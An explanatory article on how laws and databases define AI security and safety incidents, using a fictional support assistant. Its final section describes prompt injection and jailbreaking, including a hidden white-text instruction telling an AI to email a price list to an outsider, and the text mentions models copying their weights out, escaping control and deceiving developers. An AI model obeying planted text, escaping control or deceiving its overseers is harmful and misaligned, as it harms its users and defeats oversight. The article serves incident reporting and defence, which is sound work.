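# AI security and safety incidents beyond personal-data breaches: what should count, and how to classify it

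## What a data breach is, and how an AI application is built

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which the development, use, failure or compromise of an AI system causes harm or, on wider definitions, nearly causes it. The idea borrows from computer security, which has long had names for break-ins, leaks and outages, and from fields such as aviation, where investigators study accidents and near accidents whether or not anyone intended them. Many organisations first consider what to record and report because of the law on personal-data breaches, which covers a narrower set of events. That law is a reasonable starting point because it defines a breach fairly exactly, but an AI system can fail badly without any breach of personal data.

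### Personal-data breaches

Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal-data breach as "a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, such as a name, a location record or an online identifier. The definition does not cover a company's wholesale price list.

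The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data-protection authorities coordinate their work, explains how to read the definition in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). The guidelines sort breaches by three properties of information that security engineers try to preserve. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, by accident or on purpose, and availability means that the people entitled to it can get it when they need it. One event can damage all three. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, and the attackers may copy the files first. The guidelines also treat records as lost when an organisation encrypts the only copy and then loses the key. A breach need not involve an outsider, since the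 EDPB counts failures in an organisation's internal processing.

The definition does not require harm. A breach exists once a stranger has read the file, but the likely harm affects whether it must be reported. Under Article 33, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must notify the supervisory authority, normally within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. A processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller about any breach. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches*, a short summary for organisations, lists discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and loss of control over one's own data as possible harms.

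The GDPR definition is therefore compromise-based, at least for personal data, because an event counts once the data is out of its keeper's control. A harm-based definition would include the event only if some listed injury or loss had followed. Much of the disagreement over what to call an AI incident is about which of these two kinds of definition to use.

The EU's notification rules may soon loosen. In October 2026 its member governments agreed a position on simplifying data-protection, privacy and cyber-reporting rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to extend deadlines and reconsider which breaches organisations must notify, though no obligation had changed by early November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The governments still had to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The definition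 of personal data seems less likely to change, because the governments want to keep it, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### Wider definitions in security law

Cybersecurity laws cover more than personal data. In the United States, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) defines an incident for federal agencies. Its definition, in govinfo's *Public Printing and Documents* (Title 44 of the US Code), includes any occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or the system that holds it. It also includes any occurrence that violates, or is about to violate, the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy.

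The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose guidance many private companies follow, defines an incident in the same words. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes incidents from two broader categories. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, such as a power failure. Analysts must then decide whether an adverse cybersecurity event is an incident. One example is an attacker who obtains an administrator's credentials at a software provider, putting its customers' data at risk. The word "imminently" in the definition makes this an incident even if the attacker has not yet opened a file.

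The EU's counterpart is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually known as NIS2. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations of listed types, including cloud providers. It defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. The American statute includes authenticity, roughly the assurance that information comes from its stated source, under integrity. NIS2 also defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised one of these properties but was prevented or did not happen.

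FISMA and NIS2 can classify the same event differently. If a thief steals an administrator's password and the IT department cancels it minutes before he tries to log in, the event is probably an incident under FISMA's wording, because the danger was imminent. Under NIS2 it looks more like a near miss.

The label affects reporting. An organisation covered by NIS2 must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. It may also report near misses, but doesn't have to. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others, so reporting can be compulsory even when no one has been harmed.

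### From weakness to harm

These texts rely on a few terms that people use almost interchangeably in ordinary speech. The example of a warehouse whose stock database still accepts the manufacturer's default password is enough to show how they differ.

The password is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that someone could exploit, even if nobody ever does. An attack begins when an outsider starts guessing passwords. International standards define an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to use it without permission, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) applies that definition to AI. An attempt that fails is still an attack. If the outsider gets in, the warehouse has suffered a compromise, which means its operator has lost authority over the system's data or controls. A clumsy software update that published the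 stock list to the internet would also be a compromise, even with no attacker. Harm is a possible consequence of a compromise, such as a lorry taking the wrong medicine to the wrong hospital.

The incident begins when the outsider gets in if the definition is based on compromise, but with the lorry if it is based on harm.

"Near miss" also has different meanings in security and safety. NIS2 uses it for an event that nearly led to a compromise, while safety work uses it for one that nearly led to harm. Pustozerova and colleagues, for example, describe near misses as "events that could have caused harm but did not". If the outsider gets in, looks around and leaves without changing anything, a security officer applying NIS2 will record an incident and a safety officer will record a near miss. Both are right by their own definitions, but adding their figures together would produce a meaningless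 total.

### Security and safety

Security means protecting a system from attackers, and safety means preventing the system from harming people. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry, argue that security and safety incidents need different kinds of report. People who report security incidents usually assume that an attacker exploited a weakness and that the operator is the victim, so investigators want to know about the attacker. Reports of harm more often concern failures of the model itself, such as a biased or invented answer, and the victim may be someone who never chose to use the system.

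Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind a public database of AI incidents, makes a slightly finer division. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop, McGregor (2026) separated security incidents, where the AI system is the target, from accidents, where harm is unintentional, and from misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm deliberately. He added that misuse becomes a security matter once guardrails exist. Getting a model to serve a request that the company hosting it did not mean it to serve is then a security incident. This seems right, but it makes the category depend on the operator's own rules, so the same harmful request could be a security incident at one company and only misuse at another with looser rules.

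McGregor also gave a reason why accident records are harder to get. Companies cooperate on security problems because it makes each company's product more secure. A company's catalogue of its own accidents would also help it improve its product, but the catalogue is evidence in a product-liability case.

One event can be both a security incident and a safety incident, as when an attacker rewrites the safety instructions in an online appliance manual and a reader gets hurt. An investigator who looks for only one kind will miss part of what happened.

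### How an AI application handles a request

Suppose a software vendor runs a customer-support assistant for two fictional clients, Harrow, which sells kitchen appliances, and Pellgate, a travel agency. Each client is a tenant, which means it shares the service with other clients but the vendor must keep their data separate. The assistant reads incoming email, searches the client's documents, writes replies and can issue refunds of up to £50 without human approval. A Harrow customer emails to say that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her £35 back.

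The operating rules are in place before the email arrives. Some are in the system prompt, a text that the vendor and the client write and the software puts at the start of every conversation. Harrow's describes its returns policy and preferred tone. The rest are filters, permissions and policies, many of them written in ordinary program code. The model will usually follow a £50 refund limit in the system prompt, but a limit in the refund code holds whatever the model writes.

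The user input comes next, here the email and any attachments. The software works out which client the message is for and which customer sent it, and attaches both facts to the request.

Next, the assistant performs retrieval, which means it fetches stored documents and adds them to the model's input. Typically, the software has already split each document into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the customer's email in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. For the cracked kettle, these might be two paragraphs of returns policy and the order record. Matching passages by meaning does not check who is allowed to read them, so the software has to check permission separately.

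Memory works similarly but holds notes from earlier conversations, for instance that this customer also had a faulty toaster in March.

All of this reaches the model as one long piece of text. The model is the large neural network that produces the words, and the vendor often rents it from another company. Prompt injection is possible because the model has no firm internal boundary between text from the operator and text from a stranger, so it can treat untrusted text as an instruction.

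The model may answer straight away or produce a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model. Here, the tool call names the refund function, the order number and the amount of £35. Ordinary code checks the request, makes the payment with credentials that the model never handles, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again. An agent is a system that repeats this loop many times in pursuit of a goal. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that an agent's tools and data sources are combined only while it is running, so the conditions that led to an incident may never have existed during testing.

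The last stage is the output, where a filter may check the draft reply for forbidden content before the software sends it. The customer now has her money, and the whole process has taken a few seconds.

Official guidance increasingly treats most of these parts as things to protect in their own right. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), lists models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data. Prompts need protection because somebody who rewrites one can change what the whole application does without touching its code or its customer records.

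Vendors differ in how much their tenants share. A common arrangement, and the one at the fictional vendor, looks like this:

| Part | What Harrow and Pellgate share | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Operating rules | The vendor's general rules | Each client's own system prompt and settings, which the software must load correctly for every request |
| User input | The code that receives email | Separate mailboxes and a client label on each message |
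| Retrieved documents | One search index | A filter on the client label at every search |
| Memory | One store | A key that combines client and customer |
| Model | The same model | What the software puts into each input; the model itself retains nothing between requests unless someone trains it on them |
| Tool calls | The refund and email functions | Separate credentials for each client |
| Output | Filters and delivery code | The customer's address on the original request |

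The separation depends almost entirely on conventional software outside the model, which must apply labels, filters and credentials every time.

### Three failures of the assistant

One night the vendor updates its search code, and the new version leaves out the client label. The next day a Harrow customer asks when her order will arrive. The closest passage in the index is a Pellgate booking confirmation, so the assistant's reply includes a Pellgate customer's name, home address and the two weeks he will be abroad. This is a personal-data breach, specifically of confidentiality, even though nobody attacked the system. Pellgate is the controller of the booking data and the vendor is its processor, so the vendor must tell Pellgate. Pellgate would probably have to notify the authority, because the Harrow customer now knows when his house will be empty.

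The leak may be hard to notice. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, observe that when a chatbot gives away another user's data, the network traffic looks like any successful request. They recommend logging the prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieval queries and the identity behind each interaction. Here the retrieval query would show the missing label, and the output would show what leaked. However, those logs are full of personal data and need protection too.

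On another occasion, a former contractor finds that his password still opens the vendor's settings page, which holds no customer records. On a Friday evening he raises the limit for refunds that need no approval from £50 to £5,000. An engineer notices on Saturday and changes it back before anyone has asked for a large refund. No personal data was involved, so this is not a personal-data breach. It is a security incident under FISMA's definition and under NIS2, because an unauthorised person altered the system and compromised its integrity. If NIS2 applies to the vendor, the incident might also be "significant", because the change was capable of causing financial loss. Under a harm-based definition, it was only a near miss.

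The contractor's case also shows a problem with defining a separate category for AI incidents. Meghnagi and colleagues define an AI security incident as one in which attack methods specific to AI damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether in the AI system itself or in data and tools it can reach. The contractor used an old password, which is not specific to AI, so this definition would exclude his case. Yet he changed how much of other people's money an AI system could give away unsupervised, and it is hard to see why a record of AI incidents should omit that because of how he got in.

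The last failure injures a customer without any intruder or leak. A Harrow customer writes that the lid of her pressure cooker is stuck. The search applies the client label correctly and returns a passage from one of Harrow's own manuals, but the manual is for a different model, which has a second valve. The assistant tells her to wait two minutes and then force the lid. She does, and the steam burns her hand and forearm badly enough that she needs hospital treatment.

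Her personal data is where it should be, nobody has altered a document or gained access to anything, and the system was available throughout. Neither the GDPR definition nor the NIS2 definition covers what happened. If the advice broke a consumer-safety rule, a lawyer might argue that the incident falls under the part of the FISMA definition about violations of law. But that would strain a statute about information security, and all seven example incidents that Nelson and colleagues give start with an attacker. The draft by Megas and colleagues covers only cybersecurity. McGregor would classify the case as an accident.

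Some of the evidence that a breach investigation would collect is also useful here, such as the reply and the retrieved passage. But an investigator would also need to know which cooker the customer owned, what the correct manual advised, whether Harrow had tested the assistant on safety questions, and how many other people had received the same answer.

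## How laws and databases define an AI incident

Neither data-protection law nor cybersecurity law covers the customer who burnt her hand on the pressure cooker. Most definitions written for AI do, though they disagree about many other cases. Anyone drafting such a definition has five choices to make. They must decide what kind of event counts, such as one wrong answer or a long pattern of them, and which AI systems are in scope, such as all of them or only the largest models. They must also decide how closely the system has to be linked to the result, and whether the result has to be a harm, such as an injury, or can be a compromise, such as a stolen file. Finally, they may set a threshold, such as requiring that an injury be serious.

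A reporting law also sets out who must report incidents and to whom. These duties can be much narrower than the definition, so an event may legally be an incident without anyone having to report it.

### The OECD and the public databases

Much later work builds on a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. Its experts and policymakers spent more than 18 months on the wording, according to OECD's *Name it to tame it*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

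- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power or water
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual-property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms.

The definition of an incident has no minimum level of seriousness, so a scalded finger counts as well as a death, though the OECD also proposes separate terms for serious incidents and disasters. The definition is less suited to attacks on the AI system itself. When a thief copies a company's model, the model has not malfunctioned and the thief has not yet used it, so the theft fits only a stretched reading of the definition, even though any security team would call it an incident. The case of the contractor who raised the support assistant's refund limit is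 easier to classify. His change created a hazard because it could plausibly have led to large fraudulent refunds.

Public databases use looser tests, partly because they depend on press reports and submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these databases. The AI Incident Database, which McGregor's organisation runs, covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Because an allegation is enough, an editor can record a case before anyone has proved that the AI caused the harm. The definition also includes near harm, which the OECD would treat as a hazard.

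The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm. The word "sudden" fits poorly with a recruitment tool that marks down older applicants slightly for years. The publicity condition excludes the contractor case, because the vendor corrected the refund limit without telling anyone. That condition makes sense for a database compiled from public information, but it would be a poor rule for a company's own register, because the company could keep an incident off the list by not disclosing it.

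### The EU's serious incidents

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" if an AI system malfunctions or is involved in an incident, and this causes one of four results, even indirectly: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list resembles the OECD's but has higher thresholds. If a faulty controller blacks out a city and engineers restore power that evening, the disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible. Only the fundamental-rights category has no severity requirement.

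The duty to report is narrower still. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, it applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems are those EU lawmakers consider a significant danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. The pressure-cooker burn sent a customer to hospital, so it may well be a serious incident. But a customer-support assistant is probably not a high-risk system, in which case the vendor would not have to report the burn under Article 73.

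The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If somebody has died, a suspected link is enough and the limit is 10 days. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could interfere with finding the causes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

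Some high-risk systems are already subject to equivalent reporting rules in their own sectors. Under Article 73, their providers need to report only infringements of fundamental rights, and the sector's rules cover other incidents. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance treats NIS2 as one such set of rules for critical infrastructure. But NIS2 covers events that compromise data or services, so if an AI system at a water company injured an engineer while every network kept running, neither law might require the provider to report it.

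The Digital Omnibus includes amendments to the AI Act, which are separate from the data-protection changes that the EU is still negotiating. Pustozerova and colleagues report that these amendments defer the Act's Chapter III requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, such as machinery. The timing is awkward because Article 73, which is outside that chapter, has applied since 2 August 2026, before the high-risk requirements take effect.

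But the Act's rules on keeping logs are in Chapter III, so a provider may have to report a serious incident before it has to keep the records that would explain what happened. A provider might even argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules, also in Chapter III, take effect. Until a court or the Commission settles that point, it is hard to say how many companies the reporting duty covers today.

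Official guidance has also been late. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September. It took comments until 7 November, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the consultation page, European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), still had only the draft, so the draft's examples, including those on indirect causation, are best read as provisional.

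### The Code of Practice and its five-day deadline

A second EU duty covers the models on which such systems run. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models on the market, to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it does not specify a number of days. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary means of complying, sets the deadlines. The chairs of the group that drafted the relevant chapter say in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

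Commitment 9 of the Code has deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days that largely match those in Article 73. It adds a five-day deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach". The examples are cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), including by a model copying itself out of secure storage. These deadlines run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must then provide updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

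The five-day limit is the closest the EU's AI rules come to a compromise-based trigger, because the clause does not mention injury or loss. How much it adds is debatable, since the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and under Article 3(49) an incident is serious only if it leads to one of the four harms. On a strict reading, the clause just speeds up reports of breaches that have also caused one of those harms.

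The broader reading seems more natural. The Code lists the breach as a separate result alongside death and infrastructure failure, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* does the same. A signatory whose weights had been stolen would be unwise to rely on the strict reading.

The Code may also apply to the pressure-cooker case. If the vendor rents its model from a signatory, and the model's advice led to a serious injury, the signatory would have 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved. The signatory might never find out, because the conversation took place in the vendor's software.

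### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
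2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
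3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The behaviour does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

The first kind requires both compromise and harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision. The whistleblower part of the same act, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, uses broader wording. It also counts access to weights that leads to damage to or loss of property, and it covers all foundation models, the wider class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

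The third kind has the same limit, so a model that escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's servers, as happened in 2026, does not qualify unless someone is physically injured. Only the fourth kind requires no harm. In practice, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, a developer must report an incident before people get hurt only if it fits that fourth clause.

The emergency rule requires a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, it covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Stolen weights that seem likely to cause their first injury tomorrow would not qualify under the first limb of that definition, because no injury has resulted yet.

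The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats the four limbs almost word for word. The governor signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can begin before they formally decide that an incident has occurred, once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has. Fines for failing to report go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

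Illinois followed with SB 315, which largely tracks the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It also sets a 72-hour reporting limit, which runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about when reporting begins. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the core duties, including incident reports, start on 1 January 2028.

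All three states decide which systems their laws cover by the amount of computing used in training. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this misses much of the danger from agents, which depends more on how independently an agent works, where it is deployed and which tools it has. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models small enough to run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Because the developer of an openly downloadable model cannot see what happens once others run it, they also want reporting to extend to companies further down the supply chain. The vendor in the fictional example is such a company, and none of the three state laws requires it to report anything.

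The duties compare as follows:

| Regime | What triggers a report | Who must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, meaning one of four listed harms | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) where the incident occurred; the EU's AI Office if the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law |
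| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | Frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
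| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, in an emergency |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents, largely as in California | Frontier developers | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, in an emergency |
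| OECD, AI Incident Database, AIAAIC | Each body's own definition | Nobody | The two databases accept submissions from anyone | No deadline |

### Harm or compromise

The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a serious incident depend on harm, while the GDPR, FISMA and NIS2 rely mainly on compromise. The difference matters most when an attacker has taken over an AI system but not yet used it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 applies only when one of the listed harms has occurred. They conclude that several known weaknesses in agent products, including GitHub Copilot, fall outside the article unless they lead to such harm. The same goes for an actual takeover. If an outsider spent a month steering an agent that ranks job applicants, then left without affecting any application, the provider would have a compromised high-risk system but probably no serious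 incident.

A harm-based test has practical advantages. It focuses a regulator's time on events that hurt people and covers accidents as well as attacks. An injury is often easier to recognise than a manipulated model, and outsiders can report it, whereas usually only the operator can detect a takeover.

The main weakness is delay, because the evidence may be gone by the time the harm appears. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually. The preamble to the Code of Practice also notes that relevant information may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of the incident. Attribution is also a problem, because a person who loses a job to a tampered ranking will rarely know that tampering was the reason, so the harm may never be reported.

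Compromise-based tests catch the intruder early but miss the case of the woman with the pressure cooker. Each type of test misses cases that the other finds, so a regime that uses only one will have a predictable gap.

### Whether security law already suffices

A sceptic could still doubt that AI needs a new definition, because confidentiality, integrity and availability are broad ideas. An agent that emails a secret file to a stranger has broken confidentiality, and a contractor who raises a refund limit has damaged integrity, whether or not the software contains a neural network. Studies that Pustozerova and colleagues cite also found that attackers much prefer ordinary methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, to elaborate attacks on models.

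Recent security law strengthens the sceptic's case. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* explains that the Act counts an incident as severe if it is merely "capable of" damaging a product's ability to protect important data or functions. This trigger is broader than any in the AI Act. Manufacturers have had to report such incidents since 11 September 2026, according to a table by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A company that already reports to a data-protection authority and a cybersecurity agency may reasonably ask what a third report on the same event would achieve.

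An AI system can fail while every security control works. An agent often acts with a real user's permissions, and Pustozerova and colleagues observe that it can carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, properly authenticated user. They say that whether this is a security incident depends on which threats the designers had in mind. They also describe failures that arise from the interaction of several components, each of which performs as expected. In such cases, an investigator will find no stolen password or bypassed filter.

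This reply works better against some definitions than others. The main part of the FISMA definition depends on a lack of lawful authority, so it may not cover an agent that uses valid credentials. The NIS2 definition has no such condition. If an agent with full permission deletes a company's order database, the event is an incident under NIS2 because it compromises the availability of the data.

A greater difficulty for the sceptic is that security reports usually treat the operator as the victim. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a model wrongly rejects a loan application, the person harmed is outside the company, and there may be no weakness for a security engineer to fix. Any reading of "integrity" broad enough to cover those cases reliably would also make every wrong answer a security incident.

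The sceptic therefore seems mostly right about compromised systems. Existing definitions can cover a hijacked agent or a tampered model if someone explains how they apply and what evidence to keep. They do not cover harm to outsiders when data and services are intact, so that kind of harm needs an AI-specific definition.

### Near misses

Definitions differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD's term "hazard" covers them and the AI Incident Database accepts them, but the AI Act leaves them out. The case for including them comes from older industries. A near miss can expose the same fault as an accident without harming anyone, and there are usually many more near misses to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

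Under the Code of Practice, signatories have to report near misses only when they are part of a pattern that may be connected with a serious incident. The regulator therefore learns about these warning signs after the incident, which earlier reports might have prevented.

An assistant that reads email from the public may receive planted instructions every day, and its filters will stop most of them. A separate report on each would make the few that matter hard to find. Security agencies have had to decide for years which events to investigate in detail. New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, for example, says that an employee on the premises who fails a single login check does not deserve a detailed investigation (GCSB, 2025). Automated monitoring adds alerts that staff have to check, and it still misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI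 in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that incident reports can expose trade secrets or personal data, and that an attacker might cause an incident purely to force a disclosure. They add that the paperwork may lead to further failures. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file.

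Aviation suggests that these problems are manageable. EU rules on reporting aviation occurrences combine compulsory and voluntary schemes, remove identifying details and protect people who report from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues propose something similar for Article 73. AI reporting would need much heavier sorting, though, because AI systems can face thousands of deliberate attacks a week and airliners do not. California will have to decide how to sort reports as it implements SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

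Near misses can usefully be sorted by what prevented the harm. If a filter blocked a planted instruction, the safeguard worked, and a monthly count is probably enough. If the contractor's £5,000 refund limit did no damage only because an engineer happened to look at the settings on a Saturday, the safeguards had already failed, and the case deserves almost as full a report as a real loss.

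## When a prompt injection becomes an incident

People use the term "prompt injection" for everything from a suspicious email to a stolen file, so a security team or regulator can't tell from the term alone whether there has been an incident. A planted instruction that a filter stops is worth recording in a monthly count. If it gets past the filter, the outcome depends on whether the model follows it and what the surrounding software lets the model do.

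### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Older software had a similar problem, and programmers found a fairly good remedy. If a website pastes a visitor's surname straight into a database command, the visitor can type part of a command instead of a surname, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately. The command is already fixed when the surname arrives, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name.

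A language model has no such slot. It receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes each new token from all the tokens before it. Developers insert markers to show where the operator's text ends and a document begins, and they train the model to give the operator's text priority. This training makes the model likely to respect the markers, but no part of the computation enforces them.

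Separating instructions from data is harder still because people want these systems to act on requests in the text they read. An assistant that ignored every instruction in an email would be useless to a Harrow customer who writes to ask for her refund on a new card. The assistant has to judge whether the sender has authority over what is requested, and the wording of the request rarely shows this. Pustozerova and colleagues add that innocent-looking prompts and data can develop into an attack during the model's reasoning, so scanning for suspicious sentences will miss some cases.

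Developers have made models much harder to fool, but OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from CoSAI, an AI security coalition under the standards body OASIS, lists prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate types of incident. It defines prompt injection as manipulating a model's input to bypass safeguards or change the system's behaviour. Indirect prompt injection does this through outside material that the model uses. Jailbreaking means getting round safety measures to reach restricted functions.

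Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap under this wording, because a user who types a trick to bypass a safeguard fits both. Looking at whose rules the attacker overrides helps to separate them. In jailbreaking, a user gets the model to break its own rules, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons. In direct injection, a user's text overrides the instructions of the company that built the application. For example, a Harrow customer might get a refund that the returns policy rules out by writing an email that poses as a note from head office. In indirect injection, someone other than the user puts the text into a web page, an email or a shared file for the user's assistant to read.

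The victim also differs. The false head-office note costs Harrow money, while an indirect injection usually harms the person whose assistant read the text, or that person's employer. A jailbreak may harm a third person or nobody, and McGregor's term for much of what results is misuse.

The distinction between direct and indirect injection is harder to apply to assistants that serve the public, because anyone who sends an email is a user. Suppose a customer forwards a delivery notice without noticing that it contains hidden text. The injection is indirect, but an investigator who assumes she wrote the whole message would wrongly accuse her.

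Indirect injection matters most for agents because it scales easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 observes that an attacker needs no particular target, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises it. An agent that browses the web is even more exposed. Anthropic's account of its browser defences explains that any page, embedded document or advertisement might carry instructions.

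CoSAI's list leaves unclear whether an attack must succeed to count as an incident. Its example of indirect injection is planting malicious content to make an assistant disclose restricted information, and a reader could take either the planting or the disclosure to be the incident.

### Five stages from planted text to harm

Suppose a Harrow employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's email from suppliers. One message contains a line of white text on a white background, with instructions for any AI system that reads it to email Harrow's wholesale price list to an outside address. The employee can't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the message.

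| Stage | In the example | Label | Compromise-based definitions (FISMA, NIS2) | Harm-based definitions (OECD, EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted | The supplier's email arrives | Attempt | A near miss at most under NIS2; an incident under FISMA only if the danger is imminent | A hazard for the OECD if harm is plausible; outside the AI Act |
| Text read | The hidden line enters the model's input | Attempt, or near miss if the model ignores it | As above, with a stronger argument that the danger is imminent | As above |
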